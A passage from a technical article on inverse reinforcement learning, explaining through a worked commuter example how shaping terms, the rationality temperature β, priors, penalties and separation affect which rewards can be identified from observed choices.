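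The two rewards differ by a shaping term. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) preserves the optimal policies in every environment. But that term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, and the log-policy reward replaces it with an average under the old dynamics. In effect, the log-policy reward assigns the bakery's value to the choice of route A, even after the bakery has gone.

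Rewards that do depend on the next state can be uninformative in another way, through S′-redistribution. If the earlier action that leads to sun or rain with equal probability earns a reward of x for sun and −x for rain, its average reward is zero for every x. In a new place where the sun comes out 60% of the time, the average is 0.2x, which can be any number, depending on x.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If the transition probabilities change, even slightly, then for any expected value you choose, some reward fits the original behavior perfectly and has that expected value in the new environment. The proof shows that such rewards exist, but an algorithm won't necessarily return a bad one. A preference for small rewards would count against an x of 50, but the data would still provide no evidence against it.

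### Restricting what the reward can depend on

An analyst can exclude the log-policy reward by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Under that assumption, the commuter can favor route A only because of where it leads. If the trip ends at the next stop, then

$$\log 0.8 - \log 0.2 = 0.9\,\big(R(\text{bakery}) - R(\text{street})\big)$$

where "street" is the stop on the route without a bakery. The bakery must therefore be worth 1.54 more than the street.

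Cao and colleagues work out when this assumption is enough. Each pair of actions in a state gives an equation like the one above, with the state values as unknowns. If the equations have no solution, no state-only reward explains the policy. If a solution exists, the reward is unique up to a constant as long as the only way to change the values and still satisfy every equation is to add the same number to all of them.

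When moves are deterministic, Cao and colleagues show that the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the demonstrator can reach either one in a single step from some common state.

Suppose a piece on a chessboard must move one square up, down or sideways on every turn, so that it alternates between black and white. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 10 from every white one doesn't change its behaviour, because the gain on each black square cancels the discounted loss on the next white one (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). If the piece could also stay where it is, the same change would affect its behaviour, because it could choose between black and white.

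The assumption may also be false. A commuter who takes route A for its trees and never goes into the bakery would produce the same 80–20 record. The equation above would still have a solution, so this check would not reveal the mistake.

Other lists of features narrow the class similarly. If the reward must be a weighted sum of chosen features, it can include only the shaping terms that those features can express.

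### Watching the same person in two environments

The analyst can avoid assuming that routes have no appeal of their own by watching the commuter again after the bakery moves. Let r be the reward for choosing A minus the reward for choosing B, and let d be the reward at the bakery minus the reward on the street. The log-odds of route A before and after the move give

$$r + 0.9\,d = 1.39, \qquad r - 0.9\,d = -1.39$$

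so r = 0 and d = 1.54. The log-policy reward has r = 1.39 and d = 0, which fits the first equation but not the second.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two environments in which the demonstrator has the same reward. Their condition is that no shaping term, apart from a constant, is invisible in both. In symbols, if functions w and w̃ satisfy

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

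for every state and action, then at least one of them must be constant. When the condition holds, either the two policies determine the reward up to a constant or no single reward explains both. The commuter's choices don't fully meet it, since they leave open how much being at home is worth.

A change in the discount factor can also help distinguish the rewards. Suppose the bakery stays on route A but the commuter becomes less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. The bakery is then worth only 0.77 at home, and the share of trips on route A falls to 68%. Under the log-policy reward, it would stay at 80%. But an analyst can rarely change a person's patience, and would have to know both discount factors to use the comparison.

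Deadlines provide similar information, because people act differently as time runs out. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward doesn't change over time, an analyst who knows the reward at the end can use the policy at each step before the deadline to identify the rest of the reward up to a constant. The demonstrator must be able to reach every state, and the available actions must allow enough different ways of dividing time among the states.

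These results assume that the analyst knows the policy exactly. Cao and colleagues note that with finite data, the two environments must also differ enough for the equations to have stable solutions. If the analyst observes 100 trips under each condition, the standard error of the estimate of d is about 0.2 when the bakery moves and about 0.8 when the discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.5. A change from 0.9 to 0.89 meets the same mathematical condition, but the standard error is about 35, which makes the estimate useless.

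### Picking one reward from the class

If the analyst has only one environment, a rule can still pick one reward from the class. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) chooses the v that minimizes the average squared reward, giving more weight to the states and actions that the demonstrator visits more often. The answer is always unique. If the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for the zero reward, the rule returns zero, because that is the smallest reward in the trivial class.

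They also bound the error in the reward that comes from estimating the policy with finite data. If the set of candidate policies contains the true one and has limited complexity, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observed steps. The bound requires every candidate policy to give each action a minimum probability above zero, because the logarithm of a probability near zero is a very large negative number.

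The error here is the distance to the chosen reward, which may be far from what the demonstrator wants. Belomestny and colleagues say that their rule selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity. If the commuter's trips form a loop, from home to the bakery or the street and back home, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the rule gives r = 0.77 and d = 0.69, which splits the preference between the route and the bakery. After the bakery moves, this reward predicts route A on 54% of trips, while a commuter who wants the bakery would take route A on 20%. The rule splits the preference because that makes the sum of squares smaller, regardless of the commuter's motives.

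When the analyst has some idea which features matter, Belomestny and colleagues suggest picking the reward closest to a weighted sum of them. The remaining distance measures how much of the reward the features fail to capture.

### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations are often hard to obtain, so it helps to collect them in the environments that will reveal the most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for choosing these environments from a fixed set, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features. After each demonstration, the algorithm chooses the environment for the next one.

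It measures the information in an environment by how much the expert's policy there would change if the reward weights changed slightly. If a change in the weights amounts to potential shaping, or affects only states that the expert can't reach, the policy stays the same and no number of demonstrations in that environment will reveal the change. The algorithm adds up the information already collected and picks the environment that would add the most where the total is lowest. After many trips with the bakery on route A, the analyst knows r + 0.9d well but can't separate r from d, so the algorithm would move the bakery.

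The calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, so the algorithm starts with a warm-up that visits the environments in turn. Villin and colleagues prove that if the warm-up is long enough and uses at most half the budget, the loss from acting on the inferred reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate holds for the worst environment in the set, and the number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. The result also limits how many demonstrations each round can usefully include. In an environment outside the set, an extra error can remain if behavior there depends on parts of the reward that no environment in the set reveals.

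The algorithm saved the most demonstrations when run without a warm-up, a version the proof doesn't cover. On sets of 100 random mazes, this version needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60. Villin and colleagues conclude that the warm-up in their theory is longer than necessary.

After inferring rewards from 100 demonstrations in small random environments, they also tested those rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for training sets in which some environments were much more alike than others.

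| Method | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 12.6 |
| Active selection with warm-up | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 19.6 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 20.0 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 24.4 |

Inferring a reward from a single environment did worse than copying the behavior, so a reward that fits well in one environment may work no better in others than the policy it was inferred from. Active selection helped much less when the training environments all differed about equally (2.9, against 3.2 for visiting them in turn), and it made no real difference when they all revealed the same things.

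The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Because the expert couldn't reach a goal, it moved at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach had the same reward. The zero reward fits perfectly in that part of the maze, and knowing that these squares have equal rewards rules out many rewards that the other mazes had left possible.

The experts in these tests were simulated agents that followed the assumed choice rule exactly, and the algorithm was given their temperature. Villin and colleagues show that a wrong temperature adds a further error to their bounds. Cao and colleagues and Belomestny and colleagues also assume the temperature λ is known, although it multiplies every log-probability in their formulas.

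## What does fixing the temperature do to the size of the reward?

The first term in Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards behind a policy is λ log π(a|s). Doubling λ therefore doubles that part of the inferred reward, even if no new choices are observed. Similarly, the commuter's record fixes the product β(R(A) − R(B)) at log 4, or about 1.386, but does not determine β or R(A) − R(B) separately.

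### Why choices reveal only a product

In a single choice, the softmax rule contains β and R only as the product βR. If we multiply every reward by a positive number c and divide β by c, the exponents don't change, so the probabilities don't either. When choices span many steps, the exponents contain values instead of rewards, so we also need to check that multiplying the rewards by c also multiplies the values by c.

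In the softmax over optimal values, each exponent is βQ*(s,a), and the optimal values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Multiply both sides by c. A positive factor doesn't change which action is best, so c can move inside the maximum, and cQ* satisfies the same equation with reward cR. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one solution, so cQ* must be the optimal values for cR. Therefore

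$$\frac{\beta}{c}\, Q^*(s,a;cR) = \beta\, Q^*(s,a;R)$$

and every choice probability stays the same.

Solving for the values shows where β ends up. Let a* be the best action in state s. A formula from Skalse and colleagues implies that any other action falls short of it by

$$Q^*(s,a^*) - Q^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a^*\mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The logarithm comes from the data, and 1/β comes from the analyst.

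The trade-off between β and the size of the reward holds under any form of discounting, as long as a plan's value is a weighted sum of its rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t). In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the later benefit has a reward of 30. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better. With β = 1, a softmax model gives exercising a probability of 27% at that point. If every reward were ten times larger and β were 0.1, the person would still change their mind and the probability would still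 be 27%.

For the maximum-entropy model, the proof is shorter. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t,a_t) + \lambda H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

with λ = 1/β. Multiplying both R and λ by c multiplies this total by c for every policy, so the best policy remains the best. Cao and colleagues liken the usual maximum-entropy method to setting λ = 1, which makes the choice easy to overlook.

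The softmax over whole trajectories works like a single choice with many options. Each exponent is β times a trajectory's total reward, so the probabilities again depend on β and R only through their product. If the environment is random, each trajectory's weight also includes the probability of its transitions, which doesn't depend on β or R.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β vary from state to state, so a person can be more skilled in some states than in others. In this model, β(s) and the reward are both weighted sums of the same features, and their product appears in the exponent. Swapping the two lists of weights leaves every probability unchanged, so an analyst can't tell from one person's behavior which list describes the person's goals and which describes their skill. Lerner addresses this by using several people who share a goal.

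The condition that c is positive also matters. If the commuter preferred route B by 1.386 but had β = −1, they would tend to pick the option they like less and would leave the same 80–20 record. Analysts exclude this case by assuming that β is positive. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Armstrong and Mindermann's broader 2018 result that an algorithm learning both the reward and the choice rule from a single stream of behavior always faces degenerate solutions of some kind.

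### Marriage markets and transport costs

Economists face the same confound when they study who marries whom. Optimal transport is the problem of matching two groups, or moving goods from sources to destinations, at the lowest total cost. Galichon and Henry (2026), in *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport*, trace it to Gaspard Monge's 1781 paper on moving piles of dirt. In the inverse problem, the analyst sees the matches and looks for the costs that explain them.

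With an entropy term of weight ε, the share of matches between types i and j minimizes

$$\sum_{ij} C_{ij}\,\pi_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{ij} \pi_{ij}\log \pi_{ij}$$

given how many people there are of each type. The solution is

$$\pi_{ij} = u_i\, v_j\, e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$$

where the factors u and v make the totals come out right. Persiianov, Asadulaev and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Entropic Optimal Transport Solves Semi-supervised Learning via Data Likelihood Maximization*, point out that the inverse problem therefore depends only on the ratio C/ε. They also note that the cost −ε log π always explains the observed matches. This is the counterpart of the log-policy reward, and its size is likewise proportional to the assumed noise.

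Suppose that among 100 couples, both partners have a degree in 40, neither has one in 40, and the remaining 20 are mixed, with 10 of each kind. Multiply the two shares of like couples together and divide by the product of the two mixed shares. The factors u and v cancel, which leaves

$$\log\frac{40 \times 40}{10 \times 10} = 2.77 = \frac{C_{12} + C_{21} - C_{11} - C_{22}}{\varepsilon}$$

The total reward for two mixed couples is thus 2.77ε lower than for two like couples. With ε = 1, this difference looks like a mild preference for similar partners, and with ε = 10 it looks ten times as strong.

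Dupuy, Galichon and Sun (2016), in *Estimating matching affinity matrix under low-rank constraints*, use such a model to estimate which traits attract each other in marriage. They set the entropy weight to 1, since affinity Φ with weight σ leads to the same couples as affinity Φ/σ with weight 1. Their estimated affinities are therefore multiples of an unknown amount of noise.

Without the entropy term, the model has no noise to compare the costs with. *Second-order geometry of optimal transport* (2026) treats positive rescaling as an unavoidable ambiguity and fixes the scale by requiring the diagonal entries of the cost matrix to sum to 1. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) also says that a model without an entropy term needs a rule for the scale.

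### What an analyst assumes about competence

For the commuter, three choices of β give the following results. The reward lost per trip is the reward gap between the routes multiplied by the share of trips on the worse route.

| β | Reward gap | Trips on the worse route | Reward lost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 20% | 2.77 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 20% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 20% | 0.055 |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a high β as modeling a highly rational person who can always identify the best option. This is correct if the reward is held fixed. But when an analyst fits a reward to a given record, the commuter's error rate stays at 20% of trips whatever β the analyst assumes, and the inferred reward changes with β.

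Another measure of competence compares the commuter with someone choosing at random. A random chooser loses half the reward gap per trip on average, and the commuter loses a fifth, so the commuter achieves 60% of the possible improvement over random choice, again at every β.

By choosing β, the analyst assumes how much reward each mistake loses. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 leaves the count at 20 mistakes but divides the inferred loss from each one by 50. If the rewards are in dollars, the commuter's mistakes over 100 trips cost about $277 when β is 0.1 and $5.55 when β is 5.

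The same calculation works for any number of options. Averaging the shortfall formula over the demonstrator's actions in state s gives the expected loss from one choice, if the demonstrator acts optimally afterwards:

$$\text{loss}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log \pi(a^* \mid s) + H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket depends only on the policy, and for the commuter it is −0.223 + 0.500 = 0.277. It is zero for a demonstrator who never errs. It is also zero for one who chooses at random, because under the model, random choice means that all the options are equally good.

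The bracket also has a maximum. With two options, it is 0.278, reached when the demonstrator picks the better one 78% of the time. With ten options, it is 1.10. An analyst who sets β = 1 is assuming that the demonstrator loses at most 0.278 on average in any choice between two options, however much their rewards differ. When the reward gap is larger, each mistake loses more reward, but under the softmax rule mistakes also become rare enough to keep the average loss within that limit.

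### When β only sets the unit

If rewards can take any value, no behavior can count against a particular β. In the maximum-entropy model, the log-policy reward fits perfectly for any λ. Changing β changes which reward goes with each policy, but the model can still fit the same set of policies.

The choice of β doesn't affect predictions in a new environment either, as long as the analyst keeps the same β there. To explain the commuter's trips, the bakery has to be worth 1.54 at β = 1 and 15.4 at β = 0.1. If the bakery moves to route B, each reward, used with its own β, predicts that the commuter will take route B on 80% of trips. The two rewards also rank all policies in the same order, since one is ten times the other.

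Setting β = 1 amounts to choosing a unit of reward, like deciding to measure a road in miles. β has the unit "per unit of reward", so the number 1 has no meaning until the analyst says what a unit of reward is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the usual model of pairwise comparisons also sets β to 1. The size of the reward matters once the analyst compares it with something outside the model, such as a toll in dollars, because a wrong β can then lead to a bad decision.

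### When the reward can't grow

Many methods limit the size of the reward, often to keep the computation stable or to exclude the zero reward. If the largest possible reward gap is Δ, then the better of two options can have a probability of at most

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the model can give route A a probability of at most 73%. The commuter takes route A on 80% of trips, so no reward in that range can match that rate. The closest fit gives 1 to route A and 0 to route B, and its size is the limit that the analyst set. Matching the 80% rate requires βΔ to be at least 1.386, and matching a demonstrator who is right 99% of the time requires at least 4.6.

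With only 100 trips, an analyst could easily miss that the range of 0 to 1 is too narrow, because the record is only 3.6 times as probable under the unrestricted fit as under the best reward in that range. With 1,000 trips and the same shares, it is about 385,000 times as probable.

The limit is looser when rewards add up over time. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total value of 10. Two actions can then differ in value by up to 10 even though no single reward exceeds 1, so at β = 1 the better action can have a probability above 99.99%. A reward range and β that rule out the commuter's behavior in a one-step problem can therefore allow almost any behavior in a long one.

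The analyst can also fix the size of the reward and infer β. Under Amin and Singh's rule that the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1, the commuter's reward gap is 1, so β must be 1.386. The possibilities are:

| Reward gap | β | What the record determines |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | β times the gap is 1.39 |
| Free | Fixed at 1 | The gap is 1.39 |
| Fixed at 1 | Free | β is 1.39 |
| Fixed at 1 | Fixed at 1 | Only which route is better; the model gives it 73% |

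Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sinkhorn Linearization and the Spectral Proxy*, prove a version of the third row for inverse optimal transport. Their cost is a sum of features with weights θ. If every change to the weights changes behavior, requiring θ to have length 1 makes the entropy weight ε identifiable. Otherwise, fixing the length isn't enough to identify ε.

The commuter example shows why that condition matters. Adding the same number to both routes' rewards doesn't change behavior, which means that many rewards of length 1 fit the record, each with its own β. The rewards (0.707, −0.707) have a gap of 1.414 and fit with β = 0.98. The rewards (0.8, 0.6) also have length 1, but their gap is 0.2, so they fit with β = 6.93. If the analyst also requires the two routes' rewards to sum to zero, β must be 0.98. Amin and Singh's rule gives β = 1.386 for the same person and the same trips,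 so inferred values of β can't be compared across studies that use different rules.

### Priors of fixed width

A prior of fixed width limits the reward more gently. Suppose the analyst gives the reward gap between two options a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Write the gap as σz, where z has a standard normal distribution. The probability of choosing the better-rewarded option A is then

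$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\sigma z}}$$

β and σ appear here only as the product βσ, so before seeing any data, an analyst with β = 1 and σ = 10 makes the same predictions as one with β = 10 and σ = 1. If the prior has a nonzero mean m, the predictions also depend on βm.

The product βσ describes how consistent the analyst expects people to be. The prior probability that the person picks one of the options more than 95% of the time is 0.3% if βσ = 1 and 77% if βσ = 10. An analyst who takes β from one paper and a prior from another can adopt either of these very different assumptions about human behavior without noticing.

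*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) uses β = 1 in two kinds of grid world. In the first, the unknown rewards for water, mud and lava have a uniform prior from −100 to 0. In the second, each square's reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and a reported spread of 3, assumed here to be the standard deviation. If a demonstrator chooses once between two rewards drawn independently from the prior, the rewards differ by more than 5 about 90% of the time in the first grid but only 24% of the time in the second. When they differ by that much, the demonstrator chooses the lower reward less than 1% of the time. The same β therefore implies a much more reliable demonstrator in the first grid. This did not harm the experiments, because the simulated demonstrators also used β = 1 and their rewards came from the same priors.

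The product βσ still matters after the analyst has seen the data. With β = 1 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1 on the gap, the commuter's most probable gap was 0.24, which predicts route A on 56% of trips. If the analyst keeps this prior but raises β to 10, the most probable gap falls to 0.13, which predicts route A on 79% of trips. If β only set the unit, the gap would have shrunk by a factor of ten and the prediction would have stayed at 56%. But raising β also raised βσ from 0.1 to 1, which made the prior ten times weaker. With β = 1 and a standard deviation of 1, βσ is also 1, and the prediction is again 79%, with a most probable gap of 1.31.

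Uncertainty that remains after inference enters the predictions in the same way. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the posterior over optimal values with a Gaussian distribution. For two actions whose values differ by μ on average, with standard deviation s, their approximate choice probability is

$$P(A) \approx \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\dfrac{\beta\mu}{\sqrt{1 + 3\beta^2 s^2/\pi^2}}\right)}$$

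where π is the number 3.14. Take β = 1, μ = 1.386 and s = 2. The predicted share of A is about 72%, lower than the 80% that a known gap of 1.386 would give, because the analyst isn't sure how large the gap is. With β = 0.1, μ = 13.86 and s = 20, the share is the same.

An analyst can avoid making β a hidden assumption by choosing the prior width or penalty weight that gives the best predictions on held-out data. If β is ten times larger, the best width is ten times smaller, and the predictions don't change. Dupuy and colleagues use this method to choose the penalty on the size of their affinity matrix. They fix the entropy weight at 1, split the couples into five parts, and test each penalty on the part left out of the estimation. Using the same method with a different entropy weight would change the units of the affinities but not the predicted matches.

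### How a near-zero reward returns

Now suppose the analyst estimates β along with the reward, but penalizes only the size of the reward. Chan and colleagues write the general problem in inverse optimization as a loss for poor fit plus κ times a function h(θ) of the parameters. Here h measures the size of the reward. Dividing the reward by c and multiplying β by c leaves the likelihood the same and divides the penalty by c, so a larger c reduces the penalty without making the fit worse.

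For the commuter, let the penalty be 30 times the absolute reward gap. At β = 1, this was just heavy enough to make the inferred reward exactly zero. For larger β, the predicted share of route A is 0.8 − 0.3/β, and the results are:

| β | Inferred gap | Predicted share of A | Log-likelihood minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | −69.3 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 65% | −64.7 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 77% | −53.9 |
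| 100 | 0.014 | 79.7% | −50.5 |

The score in the last column keeps rising with β and approaches −50.0, the log-likelihood of the best fit without any penalty, so there is no best β. A program that searches for one will keep making β larger and the reward smaller until it reaches a numerical limit or a stopping rule, which then determines the size of the reward.

The resulting reward is close to zero but not trivial. With a gap of 0.014 and β = 100, the model predicts route A on nearly 80% of trips. If the gap is exactly zero, the model predicts 50% whatever β is, and the log-likelihood falls to −69.3. A reader who sees only the two gaps might conclude that the commuter hardly cares about the route in either case.

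Tiny rewards that predict well can have other causes. In their paper on variational inference, Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL, an earlier method, on a 3 × 3 grid with a goal worth 100 and an obstacle worth −30. AVRIL's estimates of the state values stayed very close to zero but still predicted actions consistent with the demonstrations. AVRIL wasn't estimating β, and its inferred rewards depended heavily on the weight it gave to keeping rewards and values consistent. With a weight of 0.2, the standard deviation of the inferred reward was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, when it should have been between 40 and 64. With a weight of 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight of them.

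One way to stop β from growing without limit is to cap it. The best β is then the cap, so the cap sets the size of the reward. The analyst can also penalize the product βR, which prevents the runaway growth but leaves the split between β and R open. A penalty on β as well as on the reward does give a single answer. If the two penalties are c times the gap and d times β, then for a given product x the total penalty is smallest when

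$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{c\,x}{d}}, \qquad \text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{d\,x}{c}}$$

With x = 1.386 and equal penalty weights c and d, β and the gap are both 1.18. If c is 100 times d, β is 11.8 and the gap is 0.118. The record affects the answer only through x, and how x splits between β and the gap depends only on the ratio of c to d.

Chan and colleagues report that, when researchers require a perfect fit, the most common choice of h is the distance between θ and an earlier estimate of it. If that estimate isn't zero, the reward no longer shrinks toward zero when β is free. Suppose the analyst earlier estimated that route A is worth 5 more than route B. Setting the gap to 5 and β to 0.277 fits the record perfectly and makes the penalty zero, so the inferred gap is 5. If the earlier estimate had been 50, the inferred gap would have been 50.

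## What sets the reward's size when the demonstrator never errs?

The commuter's 20 trips by route B are the reason that β times the reward gap came out at 1.39. Suppose instead that the commuter takes route A on all 100 trips. With g for the gap R(A) − R(B), the log-likelihood is

$$\log L(g) = -100 \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta g}\right)$$

With β = 1, the record has a probability of 0.51 if the gap is 5 and 0.995 if it is 10. The probability keeps rising toward 1 as the gap grows but never reaches it, so no finite gap is the best fit. Statisticians call this problem separation.

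The record is still strong evidence against the zero reward and against small gaps. If βg were below 3.49, 100 trips without a mistake would have a probability of less than 5%. For ten trips, the threshold is 1.05. Unanimous choices therefore set a lower limit on βg that rises with the number of trips, but they set no upper limit.

One mistake is enough to make the best-fitting βg finite. With 99 trips by A and one by B, it is log 99, or 4.60, and with 98 by A and two by B, it is log 49, or 3.89. If the commuter took route B once because of roadworks, that trip alone lowers the estimate from infinity to 4.60.

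Separation also occurs with the driver who always picks the road with a speed limit of 50, if the square of the speed is a feature. The fit then keeps improving as the weights grow.

### When a finite fit exists

With more than two options, the Bradley-Terry model has a finite best fit exactly when the graph of wins is strongly connected. This graph has an arrow from each option to every option it has beaten at least once, and it is strongly connected if the arrows lead from every option to every other, directly or through other options. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit the condition to Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957).

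To see why it is necessary, suppose the options can be split into two groups such that the second has never won against the first. Raising every reward in the first group by the same amount leaves the comparisons within each group unchanged and makes every win over the second group more probable. If the groups have been compared at all, the likelihood keeps rising as the first group's rewards increase without limit. Requiring the rewards to sum to zero doesn't help, because it only removes the freedom to add a constant to all of them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the same condition is necessary and sufficient under constraints of this kind.

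When the condition fails, some of the gaps may still be finite. Suppose there is a third route, C. If the commuter sometimes prefers A to B and sometimes B to A, but never prefers C to either, the gap between A and B is finite and the gaps to C are infinite. If the commuter always prefers A to both and never compares B with C, the probability of choosing B over C can be anything. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives a procedure that sorts every pair into one of these cases before fitting.

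Large gaps also make the condition harder to meet. Bong and Rinaldo measure the information that a comparison provides about the gap, which for two options is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when the options are equally good and 0.0066 when βg is 5, so it takes about 38 comparisons at the larger gap to provide as much information as one between equally good options. They prove that if the comparisons provide enough information in every direction, the condition fails with a probability of at most 2/√d for d options. The bound is 2% for 10,000 options, but for two options it is above 1 and so useless.

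*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models trained on human comparisons face the same risk, because people often judge each pair only once.

### Penalties and imaginary trips

The usual remedy is a penalty. Take β = 1 and subtract half the squared gap from the log-likelihood, which amounts to a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1. For n trips, all by route A, the analyst maximizes

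$$-n\log(1+e^{-g}) - \tfrac{1}{2}g^2$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $g\,(1+e^{g}) = n$. The solutions are:

| Trips, all by route A | Inferred gap | Predicted share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 100 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 5.25 | 99.5% |

Part of this growth is justified. A commuter with a gap of 1.63 has about a 2 in 100 million chance of making 100 trips without a mistake, so the longer record is evidence of a stronger preference. But the inferred gap also depends on how long the analyst watched. A commuter with a true gap of 5 has a 94% chance of making ten trips without a mistake and a 51% chance of making 100. The analyst could easily infer a gap of 1.63 or 3.36 for this person, depending only on when the recording stopped. The analyst would also infer 1.63 after watching ten trips by someone with a true gap of 50.

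This can distort comparisons between preferences. If a person chose the train over the car 10 times out of 10 and tea over coffee 100 times out of 100, the penalized fit makes the preference for tea about twice as large as the preference for the train. An analyst might conclude that the person cares more about drinks than about travel, when the person only chose between drinks more often.

The gap depends on the weight of the penalty as much as on the number of trips, n. If the penalty is c times half the squared gap, the solution depends only on n/c, so ten trips with a penalty a tenth as heavy also give a gap of 3.36. If the analyst subtracts the penalty from the average log-likelihood per trip instead of the total, the gap depends only on c.

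Here β also changes more than the reward's unit. Under the original penalty, raising β from 1 to 10 lowers the gap g inferred from ten trips from 1.63 to 0.52, but raises βg from 1.63 to 5.25. With the 80–20 record, βg would have stayed close to 1.39 unless the penalty was heavy. An error-free record is consistent with any large value of βg, so the penalty and β determine βg as well as g.

*Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (2020) describes a prior that has the same effect as adding imaginary games for each team against an average opponent, half of them won and half lost. Every team then has at least a fraction of a loss, so the fit is finite. In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) finds that both this prior and the Gaussian meet criteria such as treating all teams alike. The analyst must still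 set a free parameter in each.

Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, recommend a Cauchy prior with a scale of 2.5 for most coefficients. This prior resembles adding half a success and half a failure to the data, but its longer tails shrink large coefficients less. They justify the scale by arguing that a typical change in an input rarely shifts the log-odds by more than 5, which is enough to move a probability from 1% to 50%. The prior is a sensible default for predicting votes or doses, but for an inferred reward it is an assumption about how strong people's preferences usually are.

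### Bounds and stopping times

An analyst can also require every reward to lie between −B and B, which guarantees that a finite fit exists. For an error-free commuter, the fit gives a reward of B to route A and −B to route B, however many trips there are. Bong and Rinaldo object that the analyst must know B in advance, which they consider unrealistic in many applications.

With neither a penalty nor a bound, a computer program still returns a finite number because it has to stop at some point. Butler and Whelan say that a fitting routine usually reaches its iteration limit because some of the estimates don't exist. Gelman and colleagues give an example with 1964 voting data in which the reported coefficient depends on the number of iterations.

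Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that on separable data, the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. For the commuter, with β = 1, a step size of 1 and the loss averaged over trips, the gap is about 4.6 after 100 steps, 9.2 after 10,000 and 13.8 after a million. It grows at the same rate for ten unanimous trips as for 100.

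The table compares the gaps that these methods give for the same commuter at β = 1.

| Method | 10 trips | 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of half the squared gap | 1.63 | 3.36 |
| One imaginary win and one loss per route | 2.76 | 4.78 |
| Half an imaginary trip by each route | 3.04 | 5.30 |
| Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 | 3.21 | 5.84 |
| Rewards between −3 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 steps of gradient descent | 4.6 | 4.6 |

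With several options, the method can also affect the relative sizes of the gaps. Soudry and colleagues prove that the weights tend toward the direction with the largest margin, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a given length of the weight vector. If someone always prefers A to B and B to C, the limiting rewards are proportional to (1, 0, −1). The gaps are equal even if the person loves A and finds B only slightly better than C. Soudry and colleagues add that changing the optimizer, for example to Adam, can change the limiting direction.

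### Is the true reward always a best fit?

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) claim in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that if a person always chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β the analyst assumes. They therefore argue that a low β is fairly safe, since it would do no harm even if the person chose perfectly.

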